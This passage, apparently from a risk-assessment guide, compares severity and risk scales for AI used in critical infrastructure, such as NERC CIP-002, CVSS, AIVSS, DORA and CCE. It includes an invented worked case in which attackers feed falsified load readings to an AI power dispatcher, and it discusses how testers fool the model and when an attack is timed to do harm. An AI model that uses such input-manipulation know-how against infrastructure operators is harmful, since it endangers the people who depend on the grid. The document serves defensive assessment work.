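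Severity affects the target level of protection, because a plant whose failure could kill people would normally have a higher target than one whose failure could only spoil a batch. But failures in two zones with the same target can have very different consequences, since a low-hazard process that attracts skilled attackers may need as much protection as a dangerous one that doesn't.

AI makes the levels harder to interpret. Their definitions depend partly on the attacker's skill, and a language model helped the intruder in Monterrey recognise an industrial gateway. If such help becomes common, more attackers will have the specialist knowledge that separates SL 3 from SL 2, and an operator may have to raise a target even though nothing in the plant has changed. The levels also apply to zones that the operator controls, so a forecasting system could achieve SL 3 and still give a false forecast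 if someone altered the weather data before it reached the system.

### Impact ratings on the North American grid

Another approach is to rate equipment by what would happen if it failed or someone misused it. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes binding reliability standards for the high-voltage grid, does this in NERC's *CIP-002-8*. The rating determines which other cybersecurity rules apply. These are the main criteria:

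| Rating | Computer systems that qualify |
|---|---|
| High | Those at control centres of reliability coordinators, which oversee wide areas, and at centres that balance supply and demand for at least 3,000 megawatts of generation |
| Medium | Shared systems at a power plant of at least 1,500 megawatts; systems associated with lines of 500 kilovolts or more; automatic load shedding of at least 300 megawatts under one control system; smaller control centres |
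| Low | Other systems associated with control centres, substations, power plants and restoration equipment that the standard covers |

For centres that control transmission lines, the standard uses points. Each 345-kilovolt line counts for 1,300, and a total above 6,000 earns a medium rating, so a centre that controls only such lines needs at least five. NERC chose the threshold after a field test. The US federal energy regulator, FERC, approved the new version on 19 March in *North American Electric Reliability Corporation; Order Approving Reliability Standard CIP-002-8* (2026). That version cannot take effect before July 2026 or before version 7 does.

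Under NERC's definitions, the ratings apply only to equipment whose loss or misuse would harm the grid within 15 minutes. An operator can't exempt a device on the grounds that it has a backup. At large power plants, a shared system is rated medium only if it could disrupt 1,500 megawatts within 15 minutes.

A day-ahead demand forecaster would normally fail the test. For example, a false forecast in the morning could empty a battery at 17:00 and cause a shortage at 18:00. A forecaster that directly set generator output every five minutes would probably pass, and so would the voltage model that starts emergency measures within seconds.

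This limit focuses the rules on systems that leave no time to react, which is sensible for conventional controls. But it considers only how fast harm develops and ignores its size. If the same false forecast emptied forty 50-megawatt batteries, the grid would be 2,000 megawatts short, and the forecasting model might still have no rating. Each battery is also well below the threshold for a large power plant. If one company ran 30 of them from a single control centre, their combined 1,500 megawatts would give the centre a medium rating, but if forty utilities ran one each, none would reach that figure.

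The standard has no specific rule for AI or cloud services, so their rating depends on what they can do to the grid. A cloud service that could open circuit breakers within 15 minutes would probably be covered. Its rating is less clear, because the high category applies to systems "used by and located at" a control centre, and the service might run in another company's data centre. The duties fall on the grid companies, not on a supplier that sells the same forecast to all of them.

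*FERC emphasizes cyber impact rating compliance* (Beard, 2025) quotes an audit report in which the regulator warned that a company miscategorising its systems "may not apply the required controls consistent with the risk".

### Scores for software flaws

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) scores a flaw in software or hardware from 0 to 10. Its base score combines how easy the flaw is to exploit with its effects on the flawed system and on others connected to it. The *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023), published by FIRST, the association of security teams that maintains CVSS, explains that the base score measures severity, not risk. That score rates the flaw in general, so a flaw gets the same base score in a controller that heats a greenhouse as in an identical one that heats a hospital.

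Version 4 added two ways to record physical danger. One is a supplemental safety metric, which the product's maker can set to "present" or "negligible". CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the handling of software flaws, says in *Safety* that "present" corresponds to consequences that IEC 61508 classes as marginal, critical or catastrophic. But supplemental metrics don't change the final score, according to FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System Version 4.0*.

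The operator can make a separate safety assessment that changes the score. CERT/CC's *CVSS v4 Equivalence Set EQ4* applies the value "safety" when exploiting the flaw could predictably injure a person. The operator has to add this assessment because the US National Vulnerability Database, which many companies use as their source, publishes only base scores. A waterworks that repairs flaws in order of published score may therefore fix one in an office server before one in a chlorine pump.

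CVSS also applies only to flaws in products. If an attacker changes a public weather feed, the forecasting software may work as its maker intended, so there may be no flaw to score.

The security non-profit OWASP has proposed an extension for AI agents, the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS). Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, announced the latest draft in March, and Spektion, a security company, still described it as early-stage in the middle of the year. An assessor gives the agent 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of ten factors, including autonomy, access to tools and memory, and then calculates:

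uplift = (10 − CVSS score) × (sum of factors ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS = (CVSS score + uplift) × mitigation factor

The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers are already exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists and 0.5 if the flaw is only theoretical. The mitigation factor runs from 1 for weak safeguards to 0.67 for strong ones.

Suppose the boiler's maintenance agent has a flaw with a CVSS score of 5.0, its factors add up to 6, and someone has demonstrated the attack. The uplift is 5 × 0.6 × 0.97 = 2.9, and with weak safeguards the AIVSS score is 7.9, which is "high". If an engineer then has to approve every action, autonomy falls from 1 to 0 and the score falls to 7.4, still high. The change from closed-loop to advisory AI lowers the score by half a point, unless the assessor also counts the approval as a safeguard.

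That seems too little for physical equipment, where approval can decide whether a false instruction reaches a valve. Access to operational technology gets the maximum score for tools, but none of the ten factors describes what the equipment could do to people. OWASP warns users not to average the scores or to assume that the step from 5 to 6 equals the step from 9 to 10. The score may help users decide which of an agent's flaws to fix first, but it can't replace an estimate of physical consequences.

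### Scales for incidents

Governments grade cyber incidents mainly to decide who should respond. The United States uses levels from 0 to 5. A level 3 incident is likely to demonstrably affect matters such as public safety, national security or the economy. A level 5 incident poses an imminent threat to wide-scale infrastructure services, the stability of the government or people's lives. Britain uses six categories, of which category 1, a national emergency, is the most severe.

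Some of the judgement behind such grades isn't public. US-CERT's *NCISS Incident Scoring Demo* calculates a score from weighted answers about an incident, such as its effect on the victim's functions, but the weights are "notional" and differ from those the government uses. The reports that assessors rely on also vary. *Everyone Needs AIR*, a 2025 paper on incident reporting, finds that OT has no common report structure comparable to the standards for ordinary IT, so exchanges between organisations are fragmented and inconsistent.

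*Reducing OT Incident Impact Inflation* (Peterson, 2026) describes a newer score, for OT incidents alone, meant to show the public within 12 hours whether an incident deserves attention. OT professionals rate severity, reach and duration from 1 to 10. These ratings are multiplied together and divided by 100 to give the score. The 2021 ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, which interrupted fuel supplies in the eastern United States, scores 3.9, and the December 2015 attack in Ukraine scores 2.9. An overflowing water tank in Muleshoe, Texas, scores 0.0, although it led to a congressional hearing.

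Because the three ratings are multiplied, an incident scores high only if all three are high. An explosion that killed ten people at one plant might get 10 for severity but only 2 each for reach and duration. Its score would be 0.4, slightly below the 0.5 for an attempt to alter the water treatment in Oldsmar, Florida. Multiplying may suit a scale of disruption to society, but the score would be a bad guide to safety spending. The score also measures what happened, so a near miss like Triton would rate low. Peterson accepts that specialists need more detail and doesn't intend the score for them.

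Financial firms in the EU have the most exact thresholds. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires them to report major incidents. An incident is major if it affects critical services and either involves malicious access that could lead to data losses or meets at least two of a set of thresholds. These include:

- more than 10% of the clients who use the service, or more than 100,000 clients;
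- more than 10% of the usual daily number or value of transactions;
- a duration of more than 24 hours, or more than two hours of downtime for critical services;
- effects in at least two EU countries;
- costs and losses above €100,000.

Reputational damage and data losses have separate tests. In the earlier example, a manipulated fraud model blocked an extra 2% of a bank's 10 million daily payments, which is below the threshold for transactions. But the incident would be major if the 200,000 blocked payments belonged to more than 100,000 clients and the almost 17,000 hours of staff time cost more than €100,000. If a trading agent lost the same amount after reading false news, the loss might not count as an incident, because DORA covers events that compromise the security of a firm's systems and nobody would have broken into the firm's systems.

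### One outage on several scales

Suppose an attacker deceives an AI system that controls switches on a local power network. The system cuts off power for six hours to 50,000 customers, who together use 100 megawatts. Nobody is hurt, and the equipment still works afterwards.

| Scale | Grade for this event | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| SIL | None | Grades the reliability of a safety function |
| SL | None | Grades the attacker to withstand |
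| CIP-002 | None | Rates equipment before any event, mostly on the high-voltage grid |
| CVSS and AIVSS | None | Grade a flaw, whether the outage lasts six minutes or six hours |
| US incident levels | Probably 2 or 3 | Depends on how assessors judge the effect on safety and the economy |
| OT impact score | Roughly 1 to 1.5 | Assumes the severity and duration ratings for Ukraine in 2015, with a third to half of the reach |
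| DORA | None for the power company | Applies to financial firms |

The 2015 attack in Ukraine is a convenient comparison for the OT score because it also lasted up to six hours, although it affected 225,000 customers. The actual score would depend on who rated the event, and the reach rating might not fall in proportion to the number of customers.

Under CIP-002, an automatic load-shedding system that could disconnect 300 megawatts would normally be rated medium even after decades without causing an outage, while the local switching system that caused this event might have no rating.

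A bank can grade a similar event under DORA. If a fault stopped 50,000 customers from making payments for six hours, the downtime would meet one threshold. At a bank where 400,000 clients use the service, the fault would affect 12.5% of them, which would meet a second threshold and make the incident major. At a bank with 5 million, the 50,000 customers would be just as inconvenienced, but they would be only 1% of clients, so the bank would have to report the fault only if it met another threshold, such as losses above €100,000.

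Time of year matters more for the power cut than for the payments. Six hours without electricity is mostly a nuisance on a mild afternoon, but on a freezing night it could kill people who depend on electric heating or medical equipment. The US levels and the severity rating in the OT score can reflect that difference if the assessor knows who lost power and how cold it was.

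## How is a risk assessment carried out?

A severity grade for a power cut doesn't show how likely the power cut is or what the operator should do about it. A risk assessment has to cover both. For AI in infrastructure, an assessor can combine older methods for industrial plants with tests of the model, in roughly this order:

1. List the AI components and what each can change.
2. Decide which consequences would be intolerable.
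3. Trace how an attacker could get from a point of access to one of those consequences.
4. Test the model, then the whole control loop around it.
5. Estimate the likelihood of each stage as a range.
6. Decide which risks to reduce and how.
7. Repeat the work when the model or its permissions change.

### Listing the components

*Cyber Attack and Defense Use Cases for Autonomous and Remote Operations* (Spirito, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) assesses a hypothetical nuclear reactor run by an autonomous system. It divides the system into processes, components and functions, and identifies everything an attacker might interfere with. These targets include the sensor database and the learned models. They also include the supplier's experts, the programming tools and a quarterly update, which a list of models alone would miss.

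The hypothetical reactor came with a full technical description of its software, but a utility that buys a product whose internal workings it cannot inspect may be able to list only the product's inputs, outputs and connection to the supplier. The utility can still use that list to record what the product can change, either directly or through a person who follows its advice.

Catalogues of known attacks can help an assessor avoid gaps. Carroll proposes matching ATLAS, one such catalogue, with the MIT AI Risk Repository, which collects hundreds of risks from published frameworks. The matching is qualitative, so it doesn't estimate likelihood or physical harm.

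### Starting from intolerable consequences

In Consequence-driven Cyber-informed Engineering (CCE), a method from Idaho National Laboratory, engineers start with the worst results and work backwards to how an attack could cause them. They assume that if skilled and determined attackers target a network, it "can and will be penetrated". Assessors who instead begin with every possible attack will spend most of their time on attacks that do little damage.

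*CCE Phase 1* (Freeman, Johnson and St. Michel, 2020) describes four phases. The team first decides which events would be catastrophic for the organisation. It then maps the systems behind those events and looks for "unverified trust", such as a controller that accepts a supplier's data without checking it. In the third phase, the team works out what an attacker would need to know and have access to. In the fourth, it tries to make the events impossible to cause by cyber means or, failing that, easier to detect and recover from. The documents the team collects would also be useful to an attacker, so the team needs a plan to protect them before it starts.

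In the first phase, the team assumes that the attacker already has passwords, physical access, expert knowledge and money. It lists harmful events, including past accidents, and removes any that nobody could cause by cyber means. It then scores the rest. The example for a power company rates each event 0, 1, 3 or 5 on six criteria and adds them up with weights:

score = 3 × area + 3 × duration + 3 × breadth + 2 × confidence + 2 × safety + cost

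Breadth is how many systems the attack affects and how much harder that makes recovery. Confidence is whether the owner can trust the system after restoring it. The maximum score is 70 points. Freeman and colleagues give 38 points (54%) to a real accident that cost $42 million, in which a plant lost power, its oil pumps failed to start and a steam turbine was badly damaged.

The confidence criterion is especially relevant to AI. Spirito and colleagues warn that if an attacker tampered with a reactor's algorithms, identifying the compromised ones would take a long time. The AI might have to stay off for weeks, even if power returned within hours.

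A serious weakness of adding up the ratings is that an event that killed several people but rated low on everything else would score 22 points, or 31%, well below the turbine accident. Organisations can change the weights, but raising the weight for safety from 2 to 3 would only bring this event to 36%, compared with 52% for the turbine accident. A company that regards deaths as intolerable should treat them as a separate threshold.

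MITRE's *Principles for Reducing AI Cyber Risk in Critical Infrastructure* (2023) applies the same order to AI. It recommends first defining unacceptable consequences, then deciding whether to use AI for a function at all, and then deciding how much to secure it. An assessment could therefore end at the second step, with a decision to keep the conventional controller.

### A worked case

This example and its numbers are invented. A utility uses an AI dispatcher to divide a town's electricity supply between two lines. The dispatcher reads the load on each line and shifts power between them without human approval. If an attacker makes a busy line look idle, the dispatcher may send too much power through it. A conventional limiter should block the change as the line nears its limit. If the limiter fails, 50,000 customers who together use 100 megawatts lose power for six hours, a loss of 300,000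 customer-hours.

On the CCE example scale, this outage might rate 3 for safety, because it could endanger people outside the utility's premises, and 1 for everything else. That gives 18 points, or 26%. If forty utilities had the same outage at once because they used the same dispatcher, area and breadth would rise to 5. The score would then be 60%. A team that studied only events above 50% would drop the single outage and investigate the shared supplier.

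For the single utility, the assessor makes three estimates:

- an attacker gains access to the dispatcher's input 0.1 times a year, or once in ten years;
- 0.3 of the manipulations get past the input checks and mislead the dispatcher;
- the limiter fails to stop 0.05 of the resulting false instructions.

The expected loss is then

0.1 × 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.0015 outages a year

0.0015 × 300,000 = 450 customer-hours a year.

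That is one outage in about 670 years, or a 3% chance over 20 years. The loss of 450 customer-hours a year is a long-run average. Almost every year would have no loss, and the loss would be 300,000 customer-hours in a year with an outage.

If the dispatcher only gives advice and operators accept 20% of the false advice, the expected loss falls to 90. The limiter's wiring affects the loss more. For example, the limiter might read the same sensor whose readings the attacker has falsified, and therefore fail half the time.

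| Arrangement | Outages a year | Expected customer-hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| Closed loop, limiter has its own sensor | 0.0015 | 450 |
| Advisory, limiter has its own sensor | 0.0003 | 90 |
| Closed loop, limiter shares the falsified sensor | 0.015 | 4,500 |
| Advisory, limiter shares the falsified sensor | 0.003 | 900 |

The advisory system with a shared sensor has twice the expected loss of the closed-loop system with a separate sensor. This may understate the advisory system's loss, because the operators' screen might show the same false reading. If that led the operators to accept 80% of the false advice, the expected loss would be 3,600.

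### How wide is the answer?

Nobody could know those inputs precisely. For example, ten years without a known intrusion wouldn't rule out a true rate of 0.3 a year. The ranges below are also assumptions, but they are closer to what an assessor could defend. The last column shows the results of changing one input at a time in the closed-loop case while keeping the others at their central values.

| Input | Central value | Range | Expected customer-hours a year |
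|---|---|---|---|
| Times a year an attacker gains access | 0.1 | 0.02 to 0.5 | 90 to 2,250 |
| Share of manipulations that pass the checks | 0.3 | 0.1 to 0.6 | 150 to 900 |
| Share of false instructions the limiter misses | 0.05 | 0.01 to 0.5 | 90 to 4,500 |
| Customer-hours lost in an outage | 300,000 | 100,000 to 900,000 | 150 to 1,350 |

The limiter contributes the most uncertainty, mainly because the assessor doesn't yet know whether it shares a sensor with the dispatcher. An engineer could probably find out in an afternoon from the wiring drawings. If the sensors are separate, the upper end of the limiter's range might fall to 0.1 and the corresponding loss to 900. Checking the drawings would probably reduce the uncertainty more than spending weeks refining the estimate of how often attackers get in.

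The expected loss is 2 customer-hours a year if every input is at its lowest value and 135,000 if every input is at its highest, but all four estimates are unlikely to be wrong in the same direction. If the assessor is 90% sure of each range, the errors are independent and each input follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the expected loss has a 90% range of about 30 to 9,500. The median is about 520, but the average is about 2,300 because a few very high values pull it up. The single figure of 450 therefore understates the average loss about fivefold.

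The true range may be even wider, because the errors are probably not independent. An attacker skilled enough to gain frequent access would also tend to be better at getting past the checks.

### What tests of the model can contribute

Model tests can help with the second estimate. Suppose testers who know everything about the dispatcher fool it in 90 of 100 attempts, but the input checks would have rejected 60 of those 90. The remaining 30 out of 100 attempts give the figure of 0.3. A supplier or journalist might quote the 90% attack success rate, which is 600 times the yearly chance of an outage in the central case (0.15%). The 90% doesn't account for the input checks, the limiter or how often anyone gains access.

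The overall success rate can also make an attack look less dangerous than it is. Suppose that ten of the 100 attempts were made when the line was busy enough to overload, and eight of them got past the checks. Of the other 90, 22 got past, but a false instruction at those times could do no harm. An attacker who struck at a random time would have an 8% chance of producing a dangerous instruction, while one who waited for a busy hour would have an 80% chance. Using 0.8 instead of 0.3 raises the expected loss from 450 to 1,200. Testers should therefore report results separately for the conditions in which a wrong output can do harm.

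An intruder can also keep trying if nobody notices, so testers need to record whether the checks alert anyone to a failed attempt or just discard the bad reading.

To estimate the limiter's reliability, testers need to test the whole loop, with the real limiter connected to a simulated grid. If the limiter works in all of 60 random trials, they can be about 95% confident that it fails less than 5% of the time. Showing with the same confidence that it fails less than 0.5% of the time would take about 600 trials without a failure. But random trials may never include the fault that an attacker would look for. A single trial in which the testers falsify the dispatcher's sensor readings and watch the limiter could reveal the shared wiring that 60 random trials did not.

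### Choosing safeguards and reassessing

Freeman and colleagues distinguish protections, which make the event impossible by cyber means, from mitigations, which help people detect an attack, respond to it or recover. In their example of a protection, a PLC controls the pump that fills a tank, and a separate float switch cuts the pump's power when the tank is full. An attacker who controls the PLC still can't make the tank overflow. They recommend reviewing the costs and side effects of any change, since a new device can introduce its own faults.

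The utility can use the worked case to compare its options. Suppose the limiter does share a sensor, a separate one would cost $20,000 a year, and the utility values a customer-hour at $10. The new sensor would reduce the expected loss by 4,050 customer-hours a year, worth $40,500. If attackers gain access only 0.02 times a year, the reduction is worth $8,100, which is less than the sensor costs.

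The uncertain access rate can therefore change whether a safeguard is worth buying, but not which of the two reduces the risk more. However often attackers get in, the separate sensor removes 90% of the expected loss and human approval removes 80%. The comparison depends on the estimates for the limiter and the operators, which the utility can test.

An assessment goes out of date when the system changes. If the utility switched the dispatcher from advisory to closed-loop, with the limiter on its own sensor, the expected loss would rise from 90 to 450 with the same model. If operators gradually came to accept 80% of its false advice, the loss would rise to 360 without any technical change. A supplier's update, a new data feed or an extra tool for an agent should also prompt a reassessment. CISA warns that models of an industrial process can drift over time, so the utility needs to repeat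 the tests at intervals even when nothing seems to have changed.

### What US agencies measured

The US government tried to assess AI risks across all its critical infrastructure sectors, with limited success. *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office (GAO), examined the 17 assessments that nine federal agencies had submitted by January 2024. The assessments covered 16 sectors, such as energy and water, with a separate one for election infrastructure.

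All 17 assessments identified uses of AI, and 16 listed ways to reduce the risks. Only one estimated the likelihood of any risk, and none measured both how probable an event was and how much harm it would do. Seven partly linked their safeguards to particular risks, and the other ten didn't link them. GAO did not name the agencies behind particular findings because the assessments may contain sensitive information.

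The agencies had only 90 days, and most said they lacked data on how their sectors used AI. They had followed a template from the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) that did not include likelihood. A revised template in August 2024 allowed for percentages or rankings, but GAO found that it still didn't fully cover likelihood. DHS's November 2024 framework has a scale for how far harm would spread, but officials told GAO that it didn't cover likelihood either.

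GAO defines likelihood in this context as the probability that a given threat can exploit a given weakness. In the worked case, that would include the chance that an attack gets past the checks and the limiter, but not how often attackers try. An agency could therefore follow the definition exactly and still not know how many outages to expect.

GAO recommended that DHS quickly fix its guidance. DHS agreed, but the recommendation was still open as of February 2026, according to GAO's latest published update. By then President Trump had revoked the order that required the assessments. DHS told GAO that a wider review of infrastructure policy had paused the related work, that final guidance was not due until June 2026, and that it expected to finish by 31 March 2027.

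NIST's planned profile for AI in critical infrastructure could eventually fill part of the gap. Sheh and Stanley say in their April 2026 concept note that the profile will adapt NIST's general framework for managing AI risk to the needs of operators, including those with old equipment and widely scattered sites. It is also meant to help operators explain their requirements to suppliers. They emphasise resistance to attack at every stage of an AI system's life, rigorous testing, and equipment that fails safely. The note doesn't yet contain an assessment method, a severity scale or a way to estimate likelihood.

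No draft of the profile appears to have come out by early October 2026. In June, NIST was still directing readers to the concept note on its web page for the *AI Risk Management Framework*, where it said that the framework itself was also under revision. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that a recent executive order tells federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", so a later draft might have an unfamiliar title.

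### Do probabilities mean anything for a deliberate attack?

In its criticism, GAO assumes that an assessor should estimate both likelihood and harm. The first phase of CCE instead ranks events by their consequences and deliberately leaves out some factors that affect likelihood, such as an attacker's intent.

One argument against using probabilities is that attackers, unlike worn bearings, choose when to strike and respond to defences. Suppose intruders reach the dispatcher 0.05 times a year through a weather feed and another 0.05 times through a supplier's update. If the utility secures the weather feed, a simple calculation halves the estimated risk. But if the same attackers then turn to the supplier, the total stays at 0.1 times a year and the utility has gained very little.

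A very small probability can also make a catastrophe look acceptable. Nobody has the evidence to distinguish a yearly chance of 0.000015 from one of 0.00015, so an assessor who wanted to dismiss the event could choose the lower number, and it would be hard to prove them wrong.

Ranking by consequence alone also has a problem, which is that it ignores how hard each attack would be. Almost every large utility can imagine a disaster, and the ranking gives it no reason to protect a dam that one stolen password would endanger before a dam that would take years of preparation to attack. If the assessor assumes that attackers always get in, better passwords appear to be worth nothing. A utility with a limited budget still has to decide which disaster to work on first, so it will guess at likelihoods even if it never writes them down.

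CCE partly brings likelihood back in its last phase. Freeman and colleagues suggest that teams choosing between safeguards consider how difficult each attack would be and whether anyone has used similar techniques before. They expect attackers to try the easier and better-known routes first. This judgement about likelihood produces a ranking rather than a yearly rate. The two camps therefore disagree more about whether anyone can usefully quantify likelihood than about whether it matters.

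In the worked case, the access rate is more doubtful than the limiter's failure rate, because engineers can test the limiter but can't test how often attackers will try to get in next year. An assessor can leave the access rate out and calculate the loss per intrusion, which is 45,000 customer-hours (0.3 × 0.5 × 300,000) with the shared sensor and 4,500 with a separate one.

The separate sensor therefore saves 40,500 customer-hours per intrusion. At $10 per customer-hour, its cost of $20,000 a year equals 2,000 customer-hours, so it pays for itself if intrusions happen more than about 0.05 times a year, or once in 20 years. The utility's managers only have to decide whether they expect intrusions more often than that, which is much easier than agreeing on a rate, though a war or a new attack tool could reopen the question.

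This approach seems better than multiplication or consequence ranking alone for losses that a utility could absorb. It works less well for an event that could kill hundreds of people or bankrupt the company, because the result depends on the value the assessor assigns to a disaster. For those events the CCE order is safer. The utility should first look for a device, like the float switch, that makes the event impossible, and estimate probabilities only if no such device exists or it costs too much.
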